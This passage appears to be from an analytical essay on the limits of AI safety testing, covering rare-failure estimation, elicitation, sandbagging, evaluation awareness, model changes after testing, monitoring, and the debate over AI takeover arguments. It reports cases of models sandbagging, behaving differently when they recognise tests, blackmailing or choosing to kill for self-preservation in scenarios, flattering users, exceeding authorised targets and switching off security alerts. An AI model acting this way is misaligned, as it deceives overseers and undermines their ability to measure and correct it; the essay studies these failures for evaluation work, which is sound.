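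They trace such errors to the assumptions that the scores stay close to a straight line beyond the range of the test and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 300 uses an unusual attack, a test of 44 prompts will probably miss such an attack, and the line will then describe only ordinary prompts, but a deployment of 900 prompts will probably include one.

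Schwarzer and Niekum's result suggests that the method is least reliable when the danger comes from something unusual, as it may well in a catastrophe. They worked with small open models and a mild harm, so the result doesn't show that forecasts for the largest models are equally bad. Their remedy is to train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In one experiment this cut the squared error about sixtyfold, though they warn that a model may learn to score well without becoming safer.

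Another approach is to make failures happen more often and then correct for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers from an unsafe version of the model, then weight each one by how likely the real model is to give it. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 for a given query. Ordinary testing would need about 30,000 clean samples just to show that the probability was no higher than that. However, the method can miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

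*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too low to estimate by ordinary sampling, so developers will probably need methods like these. The methods are useful for predicting a failure but much weaker for ruling one out, because they replace most of the missing trials with assumptions about failures nobody has seen.

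### At least, not at most

All of this concerns how often a model does something under given conditions, which is a separate question from whether it could do it under better ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a capability test sets a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper one. A model that fails may have needed a better prompt, better tools, more time or a little more training.

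In a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. Repeating the original test many more times would have made the 5% figure more precise, but it would not have shown how well the model could do with a better scaffold.

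Elicitation, or bringing out a model's best performance, remains a problem with newer models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks better elicitation changed the results much more than switching to another version of the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets, shortened their records when these grew too long and let them resubmit answers. The researchers used only one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what such effort can achieve.

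Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody has a general way to tell when elicitation is complete. But a developer doesn't always need an upper bound on what the model can do. To rule out misuse by novices, testers only have to be better than novices at getting the model to perform. They may have big advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safeguards and the ability to train it for the task. If they still fail, that is fairly good evidence that a novice would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they think current tests fall short of it. The testers' advantage also shrinks if somebody steals the model's weights, and it doesn't help with an AI acting on its own, which may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at drawing them out.

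Testers could check their method by trying it on a model that they know has the ability. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a testing campaign finds the danger in 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. One clean campaign then divides the odds of danger by nine. A passive benchmark might need 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Kaur says that developers routinely build models they could use for this check but almost never report how often their methods find the ability in those models.

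### When the model fails on purpose

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does so whenever it recognises a test, the trials are no longer independent, because one decision by the model settles all of them. Let h be the chance that a dangerous model hides its ability throughout the test. The chance of a clean result from a dangerous model is then

h + (1 − h)(1 − p)ⁿ

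More trials shrink the second term but leave h untouched, so beyond a certain point they add almost nothing.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) tested ways to detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify them by studying their answers, examining their internal workings or training them further. One possible sign of sandbagging was a jump in a model's score when testers worked harder to draw out its abilities. But the scores of honest models sometimes rose too, so a jump didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

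The false alarms also mean that ordinary tests can underestimate even a model that isn't sandbagging. For now, Marks and colleagues recommend that developers train models on tasks like those in the test before measuring them, to remove any sandbagging. Developers then don't have to work out whether sandbagging caused a low score. Barnett and Thiergart object that this training can't bring out abilities for which humans have no training examples, such as finding a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

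### Novices in a laboratory

Testing people who use AI avoids some of these problems because it measures how much the AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

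Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a kind of virus that biologists use to carry genes. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

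Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that this comparison is very imprecise. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals happen to have the same upper end, but they measure different things. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, though even this difference could be due to chance.

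| Claim | After the trial |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models let most novices complete the core tasks in eight weeks | Refuted for novices like these |
| They made success on a typical task five times as likely | Very unlikely, since the interval ends at 2.62 |
| They doubled the chance of success | Open |
| They made no difference | Open |
| No novice can complete the core tasks without AI | Refuted, because five did |
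| Later models give novices no more help than this | Open, since the trial did not test them |

The claim about doubling matters most, because people worry about effects of that size and the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

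The trial also measures average novices, while a catastrophe might need only one unusually capable person. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. A determined group with more time might do much better. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, and a real attacker couldn't count on either.

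A high test score is a lower bound on performance in that test, not on real harm. Models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, yet many participants in the trial struggled to get accurate answers about DNA assembly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial included models from the Claude Opus 4 series. Its result would not have settled the doubt that led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, because the interval still includes a doubling.

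## When does the assumption of a fixed system fail?

The laboratory trial measured how much AI models from the summer of 2025 helped novices. Anyone who cites it in an argument about today's novices assumes that today's models help about as much. The blackout test needs a similar assumption. Fifty failures to cross between the simulated networks are evidence about the system tested, but the attack would come later, perhaps from a system with new weights, better tools or a thousand copies of itself.

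The fixed-system assumption is that the system model, M (the weights, tools, safeguards and setting), stays true from the test until the time the scenario concerns. It can fail even if the testers did everything right.

### "May resemble" and "does resemble"

Betz's argument about rainfall uses a weaker premise of this kind, that the future causes of rainfall may resemble past ones. The weaker premise is enough because he only wants to show that the predicted rainfall is possible, meaning consistent with background knowledge, K.

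A developer needs a stronger assumption to show that something is impossible than to show that it is possible. If a burglar's key opened a door last year, and the lock may still be the same, the key may open the door today. But if the key failed last year, the owner can rule out a burglary with that key only if the lock is still the same.

Let R be the claim that the later system resembles the tested one in every way that matters for some harmful act X, and let ◇ mean "consistent with K". If K includes the conditionals in brackets, then

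◇R and (R ⇒ X) give ◇X

◇R and (R ⇒ not-X) give only ◇not-X

So if the tested model did X, the later one may do it too. If the tested model couldn't do X, it follows only that the later one may be unable to, which even people worried about X would accept. To refute X, the developer needs K to imply R, not just to allow it.

Test results can apply to a later system that differs somewhat from the tested one. *On judging the credibility of climate predictions* proposes a "bounding argument" for judging a prediction by past performance on problems that may be dissimilar. AI testers can also set a bound, by giving the model more time, better tools and fewer safeguards than any later user will have. A clean result then also applies to weaker set-ups, and the developer only has to show that the later system is no more capable than the tested one. That is still a claim about the future, and it could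 turn out false in at least four ways.

### Same weights, different software

A model acts through a harness, the software that connects it to a task and determines what information it receives and retains. Someone can replace the harness without changing the model's weights.

In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and goal. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off.

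| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the same day, ARC Prize published a best Standard result of 62.7% and a best Provider Adapter result of 99.9% for the same model. If a threat model required a score of at least 90%, the Standard result would seem to refute it, but the Provider Adapter result would not.

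The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Moving from low to maximum effort more than triples the score with the Standard harness but barely changes it with the other. Testers who had tried only the Standard harness might have concluded that the model needed more reasoning effort, when it mainly needed access to its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support its explanation.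 OpenAI also uses the changed settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so they are closer than the official harness's settings to what a person misusing the model would have.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it lets people compare different companies' models under the same conditions. But a fair comparison doesn't necessarily show the most that one model can do.

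Budgets have a similar effect. In one set of hacking tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare results over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle. A criminal or a government might be willing to pay for more tokens than AISI allows.

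If the model stays the same but its set-up changes, a clean test result no longer applies when the new set-up adds something the model may have lacked in the test, such as a memory or a larger budget. The result still holds if the new set-up only removes things. An alarming result holds across more changes, because running GPT-6 Astra in a worse harness doesn't undo what it achieved in a better one.

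### Same name, different weights

Developers often keep training a model after somebody has tested it. The versions they save along the way, called checkpoints, may all have the same public name.

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks that had no active defenders, and gave the model a foothold inside them. Taking over one network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint took over this network in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10.

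With so few attempts, luck could explain that difference. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a little under half, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Another network, Cooling Tower, provides stronger evidence. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed to complete it, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

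This matters for the blackout scenario, where an attacker has to get from an office network to the equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete such an attack in the earlier simulated test, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

A model's name is therefore not enough to identify the system that was tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version. Anthropic released the April version to participants in Project Glasswing, its limited-access security programme. A clean result for the early version would have been poor evidence about the April version.

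A system's behaviour can change as well as its capability. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, including by feeding their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had done well in most of the company's tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

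OpenAI had tested the new version rather than relying on old results, but none of its tests before launch specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Its early explanation was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. One of them rewarded the model when users gave it a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So good results from testing each change separately don't show that the whole update is safe.

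Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not disclosing them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Such answers made up about a fifth of its responses to a selected set of questions. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. A developer who had tested the original GPT-4o and knew only that a customer was training it to write code would have had little reason to expect this behavior.

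New weights always invalidate the strict refutation, because the developer no longer knows that R is true. How much evidence remains depends on the change and on what the test measured. A short fine-tune on cookery questions is very unlikely to teach a model to take over a power company's network, so an earlier test that found no such capability would be only slightly weaker evidence. I would be less confident in an earlier test that found no bad behaviour, since narrow training can have broad effects. After weeks of further training on hacking tasks, the old capability result would provide almost no evidence.

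### When the system responds to the test

Even if the weights and the harness stay the same, a model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it. Only acting on it changes the result, and a model may recognise a test and still behave as usual.

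Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each outscored their company's older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answered honestly.

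The rate at which models mention a test varies far more. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The tests were very different, so there is no single rate at which models detect that they are being tested.

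A model's silence about being tested isn't good evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. They did better than chance on all six, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The difference in internal activity may partly reflect the style of the prompts, so it doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested.

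Researchers can test whether awareness changes behaviour by telling a model that it is in a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), doing so greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tried. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a similar line to a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and tried it on two Anthropic models. The last column below is calculated, not measured, and shows the rate a tester would find if the model recognised 80% of tests.

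| Model | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line | Rate in a test recognised 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 12.4% |

The calculation uses

measured rate = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

where q is the share of test runs that the model recognises, r₁ is its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and r₀ is its rate in the others. If r₁ and r₀ are equal, it doesn't matter how often the model recognises a test. For Fable 5.1 they nearly are. For Fable 5.2, a test would make the model look almost three times as well behaved as it is when it notices nothing.

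These numbers are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line. The line also mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, so the model may have treated it as a hint to be careful.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions.

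Success depended most on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for planted instructions. The study covers only six models, and its test cases only approximately match real ones.

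The mistakes in real sessions are worrying for the blackout scenarios. A model that mistakes a real power company for a simulation might do things it would otherwise avoid, because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models sensibly advises them to behave as if the consequences may be real even when they suspect a test, but this doesn't show that they follow the advice.

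Developers don't always publish what readers need to correct for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because without that information nobody can tell which way to adjust the audit's results.

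There is evidence that models' awareness of being tested is sometimes only a small problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are in a test. So a high rate of awareness is not enough reason to throw out a clean result. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator did decline to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. That decision was reasonable if the evaluator couldn't measure the effect on behaviour.

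A test that finds no bad behaviour can't refute a risk scenario if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour in response. If testers have shown that this awareness makes little difference, the evidence is only slightly weaker. A test that does find bad behaviour still shows that the model can behave badly in such conditions, but the rate may be very different in real use. A test that finds no dangerous capability has a separate problem, because the model may have underperformed deliberately. Success at a hard task is still valid evidence unless the model cheated, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

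### More systems, or wider access

A test may accurately describe how one agent behaves but mislead people about how a thousand will behave. After the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Suppose a developer had a 0% result from 3,000 independent runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. If 1,200 agents then worked separately at that rate, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would go beyond its authorised target.

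If the agents can communicate, one may be enough to start something larger. Suppose each agent that breaks the rules leads k others, on average, to do the same. While k is below 1, the expected size of the group that grows from a single agent is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If each agent that breaks the rules leads an average of k others to do the same, one initial rule-breaker results in an average total of 2 rule-breaking agents, including the first, when k is 0.5, and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the behaviour can spread through much of the population. Testing agents one at a time estimates how often the first one breaks the rules, but doesn't estimate k. These values of k are invented, and real agents would influence each other in less regular ways.

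Wider access causes a different problem, because a model can use it to change its own set-up. In a further ARC-AGI-3 experiment, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could run code, and the model wrote its own tools for each game. For one maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. ARC Prize says to read these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and it saw no sign that the model tried to leave the closed environment. Still, by the end of a game the system had abilities that its system model did not include at the start.

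The old result is still valid for a single agent with the same access as before, but not for scenarios that depend on agents working together or on access the testers didn't provide. A developer can avoid some of this problem by testing the model with more access than it will ever have in use, but testing with more agents than anyone will ever run is much harder.

### Putting a scope and an expiry date on a result

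The easiest remedy is to state what a result covers. AISI did this well for the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A clean result needs to be stated in more detail, because more changes can invalidate it. For the blackout test, the statement might read: "This checkpoint failed to cross between the networks in fifty attempts of two days each, working alone, with this harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. The result lapses if any of these change, and after six months in any case." The six-month limit covers changes that the developer doesn't control or hear about, such as someone else publishing a better harness.

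How soon a result should expire depends on the claim. The claim that a particular model can't cross may stay true for years if nobody changes the weights or finds a better way to use them, but the claim that no available model can cross will become outdated much sooner. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate that would produce almost sixfold growth in a year.

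A scope statement is easy to write but may be hard to enforce, since a lapsed result could mean withdrawing a product until someone repeats the test. If renewals become routine, people may also sign them without checking. An expiry date doesn't protect against an unnoticed change the week after the test.

### Testing again, with a margin

A developer can decide in advance which changes require a new test. New weights, a new kind of tool and permission for agents to message each other would be sensible triggers. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o update that there is no such thing as a small launch, which suggests that developers should not exempt "minor" updates.

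Some tests are cheap enough to repeat often. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, which is very little for a large AI company. The laboratory trial needed 153 people and eight weeks, so nobody will repeat it for every checkpoint, but tests like it often provide the most direct evidence about real harm.

Retesting also finds only problems that the tests cover. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before release and still missed its sycophancy. A developer also can't test every version that its customers fine-tune, and if it publishes the weights, it may not know those versions exist. To account for evaluation awareness, testers have to keep rebuilding the test as well as rerunning it. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

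A margin allows for improvement between tests. Suppose a developer tests every T months, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months. It should then raise the alarm when a model can handle tasks that are shorter than the dangerous length by a factor of

2^(T/D)

With tests every six months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factor is about 2.4. But in November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which gives a factor of 1.7. A developer that set its margin from the November estimate would have needed a larger one three months later. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends, though AISI says it is unclear whether they are part of a new trend.

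With a factor of 2.4, the developer would have to treat a model as dangerous when it can manage only about 40% of the dangerous length, and some of those models would be harmless. Margins also stop working when a test has no tasks hard enough to challenge the model. The longest task in AISI's set takes experts about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the set can't show how much longer a task the model could complete.

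It isn't clear what a margin would be for behaviour. A model that can take over half a network is in some sense halfway to taking over all of it, but the GPT-4o update suggests that several changes can combine to produce unwanted behaviour, with no obvious halfway point for testers to measure.

### Watching the system in use

Monitoring avoids the fixed-system assumption because it observes the system in use, with its current weights and tools. It worked reasonably quickly for a GPT-4o update. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday early use had made clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

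The drawback of monitoring is that real people encounter the problem first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Not all of them will have used the new version over those few days, but the release still exposed a very large number of people to behaviour that OpenAI hadn't meant to release. Monitoring may also require staff or software to read people's private conversations.

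An agent can interfere with monitoring without intending harm. Infobae mentions a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. Monitoring also can't help if someone steals the weights and runs the model on their own computers.

Monitoring is useful only if people can still act on what they find. OpenAI controlled the servers, so it could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, and that was soon enough to limit the harm because sycophancy does its damage gradually. An attack on a power grid might leave engineers much less time, and going back to an older model would not restore power.

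## Can evidence from present systems refute scenarios about more powerful ones?

A margin or an expiry date can cover a slightly better version of a tested system. Some of the worst scenarios involve a much larger change, to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Nobody has built one to test, so the available evidence comes from chatbots and coding agents, and people disagree about how much we can infer from it.

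The best-known recent case for expecting catastrophe from AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. In their view, it produces complicated preferences that nobody can predict and that almost certainly differ from ours, and a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children who survived, though nobody could have predicted from this that people would enjoy ice cream.

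### Alien drives or human ones?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book is closer to theology than to science. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in AI development continuing. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who wrote with Thiergart about evaluations.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The book's theory is about what current training methods produce, so it should have consequences for current models.
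2. The book offers almost no experiments on those models. Its main chapter on the subject relies on a conversation between imaginary aliens and a story about an imaginary AI company.
3. The six real cases in the book's online appendix count against the theory, because people do such things too.
4. The analogy with evolution, which has to support the rest of the argument, is a bad one.
5. So the theory has no support, and its defenders keep it only by treating every new observation as compatible with it.

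They don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, only for a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems.

In three of the six cases, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, and xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In the other three, models chose to kill someone to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario, a model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of alien drives predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, and that most chatbots, like most people, rarely behave this badly.

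S.K., who wrote a passage-by-passage rebuttal, offers stranger examples, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals and the "spiritual bliss" of some Claude models. S.K. also says that Grok called itself MechaHitler after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which very few people would do in response.

The six cases do little to decide between the two theories. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, so a model will probably misbehave in human-sounding ways whatever its underlying drives are. Human-like blackmail is therefore likely on both theories and is only weak evidence for either. Barnett and colleagues go too far when they say the six cases support the opposite conclusion.

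The answer may also matter less than both sides assume. One commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues calls alien preferences a red herring, because a selfish human who became superintelligent would be very dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues argue that because Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, Yudkowsky and Soares should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that superintelligent people would keep most human instincts, and that one of them could not kill everyone and rebuild civilisation alone. S.K. thinks a group would have to agree to do it first, and that AIs would find it easier to agree.

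The objection to the evolution analogy is better. Natural selection can act only on genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train AI models, adjusts every parameter in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like human learning, whose results are fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up in a society where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

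That is a good reason not to infer much from the ice cream example, but developers can control every parameter without controlling a model's goals. A model that wants to help people and a model that wants their approval may behave identically throughout training, in which case training wouldn't favor one over the other. The GPT-4o update may be a small example, since OpenAI rewarded the model when users gave it a thumbs-up, and it learned to flatter them.

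### Evidence about the wrong systems

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) accepts that language models are basically safe but denies that this is evidence against the classic arguments for catastrophe. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities about as general as a person's, and alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend.

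On this view, the classic arguments are about agents that understand the world and pursue goals as people do, but with more power and different values, not about everything that companies call AI. People are the only known examples of such agents, and they often plot against each other and fight viciously over small differences in values.

Let G mean that a system has this general, human-like intelligence, and D that it can secretly plan to get what it wants. Ruthenis argues

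G ⇒ D, but current models are not-D, so current models are not-G

Optimists conclude from the same models that future AI will probably lack D as well. Ruthenis concludes that the models are not on the way to AGI, and that even versions a thousand times larger would not end the world but would never invent a new field of science either. Companies want to remove that limit on capability, and Ruthenis thinks doing so would also remove the limit on danger. Someone might remove both with a small change in design and still believe the system is safe because language models are safe, which repeats the fixed-system assumption.

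Other people have objected that this divides AGI too sharply from everything else. Developers can control language models far better than anyone can control a chimpanzee, though it could have turned out that a system as useful as a language model had to be as wilful as a chimpanzee. That is at least some evidence about how much dangerous agency comes with a given level of ability. Generalising from humans can also lead to the opposite conclusion, because people mostly care about others and have not destroyed the world.

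A commenter responding to Ruthenis adds that if developers build AGI out of language models and ordinary code, work on making language models safe will be directly relevant. Ruthenis had answered that such a complicated set-up would no longer be "just" a language model.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes that answer hard to maintain, because the agents behind it were built on language models. If those agents count as language models, language models have much more agency than Ruthenis thought. If their tools and extra training make them something else, then today's systems are at least partly the kind that the classic arguments are about, and evidence from them is relevant. Ruthenis conceded even in 2023 that the title might not have been the most accurate, and by 2026 its "nearly no data" is clearly too strong.

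### The first try that counts

Yudkowsky and Soares discount current evidence for a different reason. They divide the future into "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but need them to work in the second. They argue that nobody gets a second attempt, because a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

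Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between present systems and more powerful ones. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can watch for problems and fix them. People made cars and planes safer this way, and OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

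Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy about enslaving young dragons. They argue that it doesn't matter how slowly the dragons grow, because once mature they will act together to kill you. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth matters. S.K. points to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its AI step by step and fails to notice one generation's misalignment because researchers can't read its reasoning. Such a story describes a possible route to disaster without verifying it.

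Behaviour could change abruptly even though capability may well have no sharp threshold. A prisoner waiting for somebody to leave a door unlocked may behave perfectly until then. If an AI would act against people only when it expected to win, weaker versions would be just as likely to behave well whether or not the AI was dangerous.

So the disagreement depends largely on how often a dangerous AI would act too early and get caught. Suppose people build ten generations of models before one is strong enough to succeed. If the models are dangerous, each generation has a chance e of giving itself away, independently of the others. If they are safe, none of them does. The chance that a dangerous series gives no warning is then

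(1 − e)¹⁰

Someone who starts with a 10% probability of danger, and sees no warning in ten generations, should revise it as follows.

| Chance of a warning in each generation | Chance of no warning if the models are dangerous | Probability of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.1% |

Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on something like the first row, and Yudkowsky and Soares's on something like the last. The Hugging Face attack favours the first row for current models, because the agents misbehaved on a large scale without being able to get away with it. But developers train models to stop the misbehaviour they catch. This training may remove the bad aims, or it may just teach the models to avoid getting caught, in which case e falls while the danger remains.

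### What is wrong with an unfalsifiable claim?

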